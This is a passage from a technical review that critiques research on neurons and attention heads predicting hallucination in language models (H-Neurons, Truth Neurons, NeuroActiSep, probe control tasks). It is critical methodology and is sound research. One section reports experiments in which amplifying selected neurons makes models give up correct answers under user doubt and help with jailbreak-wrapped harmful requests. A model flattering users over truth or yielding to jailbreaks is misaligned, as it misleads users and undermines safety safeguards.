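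They describe the result as the fraction of the information flow that comes from that neuron. This overstates what the score measures, because the fractions do not add up to 1. If one neuron adds 3 along some direction and another subtracts 2, the total is 1, but their scores are 3 and 2. The measure also ignores sign, so a neuron that adds its vector to the stream gets the same score as one that subtracts it.

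Gao and colleagues average the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, which gives two lists of scores per response. Only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses get the label 1. Everything else gets a 0, so the classifier has no reason to pick neurons that are active for any answer, or throughout any bad response. (Their printed formula gives the 1 to correct answers instead. This looks like a slip, since their written definition and their analysis use 1 for hallucinations, but anyone who followed the formula would select the wrong neurons.)

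The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is a charge on the absolute size of the weights:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is. A neuron's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the rest of the loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit. A penalty on squared weights adds almost nothing near zero, so it would leave most neurons with a small nonzero weight and would not select any.

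An L1 penalty makes sense only if the individual coordinates are meaningful. In the example of the rotated head, a probe of length 1 along the useful direction has a total absolute weight of 11.3 before the rotation and 1 after it, so the penalty is about eleven times as large before the rotation, even though the probe and the model are the same.

The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons in the six models tested, or about 160 in Mistral-7B and nine in Llama-3.1-8B.

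Gao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to maximize the sum of two scores: the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's TriviaQA score with the H-Neurons switched off. They included the second score to avoid picking neurons that the model needs for other things. This is sensible, but it makes the choice of neurons depend partly on an intervention. If the model still does well on TriviaQA without the H-Neurons, that is partly because $\lambda$ was chosen to favor that result.

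### How well H-Neurons detect hallucinations

For the test, they sampled one answer per question and kept equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, followed in parentheses by the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
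|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

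H-Neurons outperform random neurons by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA. Although the classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, most of this advantage remains on the general questions of NQ-Open and the biomedical questions of BioASQ. However, all three datasets consist of factual questions with short answers. When Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, also included law, finance and computer code, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains.

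The random neurons also do surprisingly well. In Llama-3.3-70B they reach 68.4% on TriviaQA, so some of the signal must be available in many neurons.

On questions about invented entities, such as who manufactures a medicine that does not exist, the classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons scores 43.1%, below both the random neurons and chance. It must have flagged correct responses as hallucinated more often than it flagged hallucinated ones. A badly placed cutoff cannot fully explain this, since a classifier that flagged every answer would still score 50%. Gao and colleagues describe H-Neurons as effective on fabricated questions, but this is true only of the other five models.

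Even the high scores in that column are hard to interpret. An imaginary medicine has no maker, so the "correct" responses are presumably those in which the model said it did not know the product. A classifier could then score well by separating refusals from confident answers, which is easy to do from the text alone.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 changes nothing, and 3 triples their output. They then measured how often the model went along with the user in four situations:

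- A question contains a false premise, for example that cats have feathers, and the model answers without correcting it.
- The prompt supplies made-up information, and the model bases its answer on it.
- The model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer.
- A harmful request comes wrapped in a prompt designed to get around safety training, and the model helps.

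Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ in all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, tripling the neurons' activity instead of silencing them raised compliance by roughly 9 points in the small models and 7 in the large ones. However, Gemma-3-4B gave in to the user's doubts more often at first and then less often as $\alpha$ increased. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes the model into states it never normally reaches.

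They do not report these tests for random neurons, even though they used random neurons as a baseline for detection. This is a serious gap. Safety training may be fragile enough that tripling any few dozen active neurons would make a model more likely to help with a harmful request. In a replication that did include random neurons, Cavus and colleagues found that silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 points, an odd result for neurons that supposedly promote errors. (Their selection rule also admits neurons with negative weights, which might explain it.)

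Another problem with the test that uses made-up information is that the prompt asks the model to answer from the supplied text, yet Gao and colleagues count doing so as over-compliance. Under SPACE's definitions, a model that ignored the text would be committing a faithfulness hallucination. Amplifying H-Neurons would therefore make the model more faithful but less factual, which is the kind of trade-off that SPACE is designed to avoid. A drop in the score when the neurons are silenced is also ambiguous, because a model that had become worse at reading would score lower too.

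### Over-compliance or something else

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means sacrificing truth or safety, rather than simply encoding factual errors. On this view, models invent answers to questions they cannot answer and help with harmful requests for much the same reason.

The best evidence for this is that neurons selected on trivia questions also affect responses to harmful requests. There is no obvious reason why neurons that only marked false statements would do that. But the training data don't contrast compliance with refusal, because all 2,000 responses answer the question and the filter removed questions the model declined to answer. The two groups differ in whether the model could answer correctly, so the selected neurons could just as well track unfamiliarity or low confidence, with the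 change in compliance as a side effect of scaling them.

One could test the idea more directly by collecting compliant and refusing responses to the same requests, running the same L1 search on them, and counting how many H-Neurons it selects. None of the four tests measures ordinary factual accuracy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply scaling the neurons is not enough for effective control. In the medical tests by Vankadaru and colleagues, steering selected neurons did not reliably reduce hallucination.

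They also tested where the neurons come from by applying the classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models to their base models, without retraining. The AUROC was above 0.5 for all six models on all three question sets, and it exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

They then compared each neuron's input and output weights before and after instruction tuning and ranked the neurons by how much they had changed, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. H-Neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, so tuning changed them less than nearly all other neurons. Their average ranks in the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, where 0.5 would be typical. The difference from 0.5 is statistically significant but, at the lower end, not large.

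This is good evidence that the signal exists before a model learns to be an assistant. It is weaker evidence about over-compliance, because a base model has not been trained to please users and the transferred classifiers detect wrong answers, not compliance. Gao and colleagues reply, in effect, that next-token prediction already rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true, so a model learns to guess during pretraining. That could be right, but a neuron that tracks obscure names would also appear during pretraining and pass both tests just as easily.

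### Truth Neurons and integrated gradients

Seven months before the H-Neuron search, *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons linked to truth rather than hallucination. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues of Inference-Time Intervention.) *Truth Neurons* ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer, while the H-Neuron search ranks them by how well they predict whether the answer is wrong.

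They used 790 questions from TruthfulQA in a two-way format. Each prompt contains the question, one correct and one false answer labeled A and B in random order, and an instruction to reply with a letter. They avoided the older multiple-choice version because Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja had shown that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without using the questions. Probes trained on the original reference answers could exploit the same shortcuts.

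The measure of effect is called integrated gradients. A gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to one activation. It can mislead if the slope changes along the way, so the method averages the slope between a baseline activation and the actual one:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = (n_{\text{input}} - n_{\text{base}}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\Big(n_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(n_{\text{input}} - n_{\text{base}})\Big)\, d\alpha$$

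Here $n$ is the neuron's activation, $f$ is the probability of a given letter, and $\alpha$ runs from the baseline at 0 to the actual input at 1. If $f = 0.2 + 0.1n^2$ and the activation goes from 0 to 2, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Multiplying the final slope of 0.4 by the change in activation gives 0.8, twice the real change in probability. Using the average slope of 0.2 instead gives the correct change, 0.4. Li, Cao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, which would give 0.42 here.

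They compute this attribution for the correct letter and subtract the attribution for the false one. When the two letters account for all the probability, any probability a neuron adds to one letter comes from the other, so the difference is twice the attribution for the correct letter. The subtraction is more useful for neurons that raise the probability of both letters, perhaps because they help the model follow the instruction to reply with a letter. A neuron that raises each by 0.05 has a difference of zero and is excluded.

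Li, Cao and colleagues then keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. On one half of the data, they select the neurons that exceed some percentage of the highest value on at least 40% of the questions. On the other half, they test whether each selected neuron's average difference is above zero, correcting for the number of neurons tested. Using separate data guards against neurons that stood out only by luck, which is also a problem when ranking heads.

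This protects the t-test but not the main result. The percentage in the first filter has no natural value, so they started at 20% and adjusted it for each model until suppressing the neurons made "a noticeable performance difference" without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values range from 1% to 25%. If they had found no effect at one threshold, they would have tried another, so it is not surprising that suppression has an effect in all six models. They did not make repeated attempts with the random neurons used for comparison.

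The search covers both attention and feed-forward modules, and the reported counts combine the two. The activations inside an attention module have no privileged basis, so rotating their coordinates could change which attention "neurons" pass the filters without changing what the model does.

### Suppressing the truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues set the selected activations to zero and repeated the TruthfulQA test ten times, shuffling the order of the two answers each time. Accuracies in the table are percentages. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, before and after suppression.

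| Model | Neurons | Unmodified | Random neurons off | Truth neurons off | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

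The drop in Llama-3.1-8B from removing the 37 selected neurons is large for so few neurons, and removing 37 random ones had no effect. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons matter for this test, but much weaker evidence that they matter because they encode truth.

Four of the six models end up within about half a point of 50%. A model would get that score by picking letters at random or by always replying "A", since the correct answer is equally likely to be in either position. A model could lose the ability to pick the correct answer for many reasons that have little to do with truth, such as failing to match an answer to its letter.

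Llama-3.1-8B falls to 43.3%, which is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be luck. The gap is almost four standard errors, since the standard error with 790 questions is about 1.8 points. The model may now lean toward the false answers, as could happen if something that held back popular misconceptions were gone. It would still have to distinguish true from false to some extent to be wrong so often.

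A simple explanation is that the model sometimes replies with neither letter. If it did so 13% of the time and guessed on the rest, it would also score about 43%. For TriviaQA, Li, Cao and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two options, so there is always a valid choice. If they scored TruthfulQA the same way, this explanation fails. They report that suppression lowered the probability of the correct letter by 22% on average across the models. Knowing whether that probability went to the false letter or to other tokens would show whether the explanation is right.

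OLMo-2-7B provides weak evidence for truth neurons. It scores 50.8% before any intervention, so it was already failing to distinguish true answers from false ones in this format. Removing 655 neurons lowers that score by 1.4 points. The difference is statistically significant across the ten repetitions, but these reuse the same questions in a different order, so the test gives little evidence of whether the result would hold on new questions. The model's MMLU score also falls to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which shows that these neurons matter for much more than truthfulness.

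The search could even find neurons that merely favor a letter. If a model nearly always replies "A", keeping only its correct answers leaves mostly questions where A is correct. On those questions, any neuron that raises the probability of "A" supports the correct answer, so it would pass the filters and the t-test in both halves of the data. Asking every question with the answer options in both orders, and keeping only the questions that the model gets right both times, would prevent this.

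Li, Cao and colleagues take the lower scores on TriviaQA and MMLU, and the roughly equal effect of suppression across most TruthfulQA categories, as evidence that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. General damage to the model would produce the same pattern, and they do not report the effect of suppressing random neurons on TriviaQA or MMLU. A more telling test would use the same two-letter format for a task unrelated to truth, such as choosing the longer of two words. If suppression also ruined performance on that task, the neurons would have more to do with choosing letters than with truth.

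### Three searches compared

The two neuron searches differ from contrastive head probing in almost every step.

| | SPACE | H-Neurons | Truth Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attention head (128 numbers) | Feed-forward neuron | Feed-forward neuron or single value in an attention module |
| Training signal | The same question with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one | The model's own answers to questions it always gets right or always gets wrong | A correct and a false answer side by side in one prompt |
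| Selection rule | Ranked in the top $k$ for both factuality and faithfulness | Positive weight in an L1-penalized logistic regression | Large effect on at least 40% of questions, then a t-test on the other half |
| Claim | Some heads matter for both factuality and faithfulness | A few neurons predict hallucination and drive over-compliance | A few neurons encode truthfulness regardless of subject |

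Both neuron studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so their results are easy to compare. One found about nine H-Neurons and the other found 37 truth neurons. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of those sizes would have less than a one in a thousand chance of sharing even one. A single shared neuron would be remarkable, particularly if it were more active on hallucinated answers and yet helped the model pick correct ones. If the lists shared no neurons, that would be harder to interpret, because the model may use different neurons to write an answer than to choose a letter.

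## Whether the selected units are special

Units that predict hallucination well are special only if other sets of the same size do worse. Gao and colleagues found that their H-Neurons clearly outperformed random neurons, but their sets were tiny, with about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In a later comparison with thousands of neurons, random neurons did better.

### Thousands of selected neurons against thousands of random ones

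Derogar Odolou and colleagues designed NeuroActiSep, published in September 2026, to predict an error before the model writes anything. They therefore record each neuron at the last token of the prompt. Their score compares the neuron's activation $z_j$ with $g_j$, the number that enters its SiLU curve:

$$R_j = \left|\, \bar{\delta}_j^{\,\text{hallucinated}} - \bar{\delta}_j^{\,\text{correct}} \right| \lVert w_j \rVert, \qquad \delta_j = z_j - g_j$$

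The bars denote averages, one over the prompts that the model then answered wrongly and one over those it answered correctly, and $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's output vector. If $\delta_j$ averages 0.9 before wrong answers and 0.4 before correct ones, and the output vector has length 1.2, the score is (0.9 − 0.4) × 1.2 = 0.6.

Subtracting $g_j$ is odd, because the neuron never adds $g_j$ to the residual stream. It did best of the three versions tested on two of three models, but plain $z_j$ was not one of those versions, so the subtraction may not help.

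They ranked the neurons using CounterFact, a collection of facts sorted by type. For each of three instruction-tuned models, they collected 4,000 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt the model answered correctly and one it got wrong. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same type of fact, such as a person's native language, but about different people. This controls for the type of question but not for how obscure the person is.

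They then kept as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (4,096 in Mistral and Llama, 3,584 in Qwen) and trained a logistic regression on them. The table gives the classifier's AUROC on held-out CounterFact prompts. The figures for random neurons are averages over 50 draws.

| Input to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
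| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-scoring neurons that vary a lot | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Last layer's residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons did better than the selected ones on all three models. The margin on Mistral is tiny, but on Qwen and Llama it is three to five times the standard deviation across random draws, so very few random sets would have done as badly as the selected one.

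The lowest-scoring neurons are close to useless, and not only because many of them barely respond to anything, since a control set of neurons with low scores but above-median variability reached only 0.57 to 0.60. The score can therefore be used to separate useful neurons from useless ones, but the top 1% it selects is no better than a random mixture.

One likely reason is that the score ignores how noisy a neuron is. Suppose two neurons have output vectors of the same length. The first neuron's mean activation differs by 1 between the two kinds of prompt, with a standard deviation of 10, which gives an AUROC of about 0.53. The second's differs by only 0.3, but with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. The first gets the higher score even though the second separates the prompts better.

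Scoring neurons one at a time also gives duplicates full credit. Two exact copies of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.70 still have an AUROC of 0.70 together, while two independent neurons at 0.66 each reach 0.72 together. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect that many of their top neurons in the later layers overlap in this way. A random set probably contains fewer duplicates, although its neurons are individually weaker.

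The random sets also benefited from including some of the selected neurons. A random draw of 4,096 from Mistral's 458,752 neurons contains about 37 of the selected ones by chance, and a few dozen can be enough for an effective probe. On TriviaQA, a probe with just 16 selected neurons beat a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream. Drawing the random sets only from unselected neurons would have tested more cleanly whether the rest of the model contains the same signal.

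Selection helps when the set is small. For sets of 4 to 256 neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. A random set would usually contain none of the selected neurons. The selected neurons beat the random average on TriviaQA for every model and size, most clearly for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but at no size in Qwen. Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar pattern within single layers, where random neurons matched the selected ones at about 300 neurons.

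These two question sets also test transfer, but only of the list of neurons, which came from CounterFact. The researchers trained a new classifier on each set. The linear version matched or beat the last layer's residual stream in five of six comparisons. The researchers do not report how random sets of 4,096 neurons would have done on these questions, and after the CounterFact result there is little reason to think the selection explains the performance.

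### Why an L1 penalty picks one of two twins

The H-Neuron search uses an L1 penalty, which usually keeps one of two duplicate neurons and drops the other more or less at random, whereas a ranking keeps both.

Suppose that neurons A and B rise and fall together, and that B's activation happens to be 1% larger in the training sample. For their combined contribution to equal twice A's activation, the probe's weights must satisfy $w_A + 1.01\,w_B = 2$. Many pairs of weights do this and give identical predictions, so the penalty determines which pair the probe uses.

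| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2, B = 0 | 2.000 | 4.00 |
| A = 0.990, B = 1.000 | 1.990 | 1.98 |
| A = 0, B = 1.980 | 1.980 | 3.92 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when neuron B gets all the weight, so neuron A gets a weight of exactly zero and is not selected. If A's activation had been 1% larger than B's, the probe would have selected A and dropped B. If their activations were identical, every split of the weight between them would have the same L1 penalty, and the choice would depend on details of the software. An L2 penalty instead divides the weight almost equally between A and B.

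As Cavus and colleagues point out, statisticians already knew about this problem. Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie described it in 2005 and proposed the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep correlated features together. The problem does little harm to prediction, because either of two highly correlated features predicts about equally well. It matters when a researcher treats the list of selected units as a description of how the model works.

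### Five checks on H-Neurons

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues addressed this worry by proposing five checks as a minimum standard for such claims. They repeated the H-Neuron search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and ran the checks. The table gives the main results for Gemma.

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate each selected neuron with all unselected ones | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 do |
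| Repeat the search on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Compare the L1 list with the top of an L2 ranking | Less than 50% in common | 0 to 25% |
| Silence or amplify the neurons, and do the same to random ones in the same layers | No difference from random neurons | Silencing lowers accuracy by 2.4 points |
| Repeat the search on other datasets and models | Overlap near zero | 0 to 4 neurons in common |

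The selected neurons predict hallucination, which they must do before any of these checks matter. Probes on Gemma using only four to nine neurons had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ's biomedical questions and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's were a little lower.

Cavus and colleagues make an unfair comparison when they say that these results exceed the original ones. They subtract 0.5 from an AUROC, while the original gaps of 11 to 15 points are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. They did not test how well random neurons detect hallucinations. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined to answer went into the hallucinated group. If refusals were common on BioASQ, the very high AUROC there may partly reflect how easy refusals are to recognize.

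The correlations are strong evidence that the list is not unique. With 348,160 neurons to search, some will correlate with a selected neuron by chance, but a chance correlation of 0.7 would be likely only with about 30 responses or fewer. Still, two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance (0.7² = 0.49). Some of the selected neurons had much closer partners, with correlations of up to 0.973. Deleting the selected neurons, searching again and comparing the AUROC would show whether the partners can replace them. Van Dijk's detector did slightly better after its 50 most heavily weighted heads were removed.

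For the resampling check, Cavus and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share six have an index of 6/14, or 0.43, so the result of 0.47 on TriviaQA means that about six of ten neurons were selected again. That is too few to call the set unique, but far more than chance, since two random lists of ten would almost never share even one.

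The L1 and L2 selections share only one neuron of ten on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ and none of four on NQ-Open. Such low overlap is to be expected when neurons are correlated. If ten near-copies share the weight under L2, each gets about a tenth of it, and all ten can rank below a weaker neuron that has no copies. The low overlap therefore adds little to the evidence from the correlations themselves.

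The intervention result is less convincing than it looks from the p-value. Silencing the nine TriviaQA neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% (p < 0.001), but silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of only one percentage point. The significance test compares silencing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with silencing random neurons.

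On BioASQ, silencing seven neurons in MedGemma lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Since a few arbitrary neurons can change accuracy by that much, the 0.9-point drop is weak evidence that the selected neurons are special. Amplifying the selected neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, which fits a general disturbance at least as well as a mechanism that produces errors. A fairer test would silence several hundred random sets and check where the selected set's effect ranks among theirs.

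In Gemma, the searches on TriviaQA and BioASQ selected four of the same neurons. The expected number would be 0.0002 if every neuron were equally likely to be chosen. The searches probably favor large, active neurons whatever the topic, which would raise the expected overlap even if the neurons had no special role in factuality, but this bias seems unlikely to explain all four. One of the four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on MedGemma's BioASQ list. No neuron was on all three of Gemma's lists, and its BioASQ and NQ-Open lists had none in common.

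Even so, a probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Two searches can select entirely different neurons and still detect some of the same errors, so neurons that predict errors need not be the only ones that do.

### A change of subject or a change of format

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi reached a much more negative conclusion about transfer. They trained H-Neuron classifiers in six domains on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each classifier in every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Code does poorly everywhere, but excluding it slightly widens the gap (0.82 within the other five domains and 0.59 across them). They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

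Their domains also differ in what the model has to do:

| Domain | Task | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia questions | Free text |
| Law | Identify the holding of a case | One of five options |
| Science | School science questions | One of four options |
| Finance | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | One of three labels |
| Morality | Judge an action | One of two labels |
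| Code | Find a vulnerability | One of two labels |

Transfer was by far the best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields involve structured logical reasoning. But these are the only two domains where the model picks from four or five written options, and a neuron that tracks uncertainty about which letter to choose would transfer between them whatever the subject.

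Format might also explain the strangest results, where a classifier did far worse than chance. Nemotron's code classifier had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Suppose that a model says "yes" too often when asked if code is vulnerable and "no" too often when asked if an action is wrong. A neuron that is active for "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on morality. No conflict between kinds of knowledge is needed. (The figure also comes from only 66 test questions, and the same classifier was barely better than chance on code.)

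Cavus and colleagues tested six transfers, all between sets of short-answer questions. All six performed above chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868 and an average of 0.73. Biomedicine and trivia are very different subjects, so this suggests that much of the failure across the six domains comes from the change of task. However, the models and methods also differ, and nobody has varied one factor at a time. Asking the same legal and scientific questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form would separate the effect of the task from that of the subject.

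Results on answer pairs are ambiguous in the same way. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, recorded activations from whole layers of three models on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. For each dataset, they computed the direction from the average activation for correct answers to the average for hallucinated ones. When they split TruthfulQA in two by question category, the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12.

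They take this as a sign that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination, not as an artifact of how the dataset was built. But the two halves of TruthfulQA have the same authors, question style and answer style, so both would contain the same artifacts too.

One of their side experiments is more worrying for methods that train on supplied answers, such as SPACE. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on supplied TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.943. But the direction from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers to the same benchmark, which is no better than guessing.

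### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task by itself, with little help from the structure of the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept it fixed, so "run" might have tag 7 in every sentence.

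These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

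The neural network probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorizing random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change how layers rank. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A ranking of attention heads by accuracy could change in the same way.

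Giving each *example* its own random label is a much weaker test for this purpose. Nothing connects the training labels to the test labels, so any probe should score 0.5 on new examples, however much it can memorize. Lee and colleagues ran this version, got 0.500, and count it as evidence that their signal is genuine. The result shows that no test labels leaked into training, but a probe that detected only the length of an answer would also score 0.5.

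A proper control task for answer pairs needs answers that recur. For example, a set of questions could include Canberra, Sydney and a few hundred other cities several times each as answers. Each city would get a random binary label, shared by every text that ends in its name, and the probe would be tested on new questions about the same cities. If a head's probe does well, the head's output identifies the city precisely enough for the probe to memorize labels. Some of the probe's score on the real task could then come from having learned that "Sydney" is usually wrong. TruthfulQA is poorly suited to this control because few of its answers recur, apart from "I have no comment."

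The choice of what to randomize depends on which shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning, where a state's position in the chain helps predict its label. One of its controls therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

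*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control task is therefore a pure memorizer. Because this makes the control task a different kind of problem from the real one, the difference between the two scores is hard to interpret. This is a fair objection to treating selectivity as a precise quantity, but a control score of 93% is still a good reason to distrust a probe.

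### The same tests for attention heads

The SPACE preprint contains none of these tests, and no later study seems to have run them on heads selected with contrastive probes. Wang and colleagues found that replacing their learned editing directions with random ones hurt performance, but they kept the same heads, so this is evidence only about the directions. Using the union of their two lists of heads or changing $k$ also keeps the probes' top heads.

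Several studies have compared heads selected in other ways with random heads, but they edited the heads rather than testing how well the heads predict.

- *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) applied the edit from Inference-Time Intervention to 16 selected heads and to random ones. The selected heads did much better, and random heads often had no noticeable effect. That favors the selected heads for this particular edit. It leaves open whether some other edit would work just as well at random heads.
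- *LoFiT* (2024) trains small adjustments to a set of heads. Heads chosen by probes gave consistently better accuracy than random ones.
- *ChainSearch* (2026) steered heads toward correct reasoning instead of true answers. Neither selected nor random heads helped consistently.

There is also some evidence that selected heads transfer to other tasks. *REAL* (2025), which ranks heads by its own method, chose heads on TruthfulQA and reused them on MQuAKE, which tests reasoning over several facts, and CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relations. Scores improved on both. The heads may matter for truth in general, or they may be convenient places to edit a model for almost any purpose.

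The closest result for prediction from answer pairs is about single coordinates of the residual stream, which Lee and colleagues call neurons. A probe on 100 selected coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.840 for 100 random ones and 0.952 for the whole layer. Selection helped, but random coordinates already had most of the signal. Only four coordinates ranked in the top 20 in all five training splits.

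The first test should compare the selected heads with random heads, because this takes little compute and directly tests the claim. If 12 heads remain after SPACE's intersection, a researcher would draw 1,000 random sets of 12, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set. They would average the probe scores within each set and compare the random sets' AUROCs on new questions with the selected set's. The neuron results are not enough to predict the outcome. Li and colleagues found many heads whose probes were no better than chance, so a random dozen could do much worse than the best dozen.

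Next, the researcher would remove the 12 heads and rerun the search. If the new 12 predict as well as the first 12, the first 12 were not special, no matter how much they outperformed the random sets.

The check for correlated features needs adjusting for attention heads. A head's coordinates are arbitrary, so one would correlate the heads' probe scores instead, separately for correct and hallucinated answers so that the labels do not create the correlation. Comparing L1 with L2 is not relevant because SPACE has no L1 penalty. SPACE ranks heads one at a time, as NeuroActiSep ranks neurons, so many of its top 48 heads might carry the same information.

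Resampling should draw whole questions, so that answers to the same question stay together, and the contrastive probes should start from several random settings. Two random lists of 48 heads would have a Jaccard index of about 0.02. To reach the 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues suggest, two lists would have to share about 40 heads.

Removing the direction between the average correct and average hallucinated answer would not show whether the selected units are special. Lee and colleagues removed it, saw the AUROC fall to 0.499, and concluded that the direction is necessary for detection. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5 on any data, even for a head that tracks only the length of the answer. Once the two averages coincide, the slope of the logistic regression loss is zero at zero weights. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe gives every answer the same score.

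## What happens when the selected units are changed

A probe can do well on a head whose output has no effect on the answer. Suppose one of the head's 128 numbers is high for Canberra and low for Sydney, but $W_O$ multiplies that number by zero. The probe separates the two texts perfectly, although no later part of the model receives the number. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the limits of probing and recommends interventions as a check.

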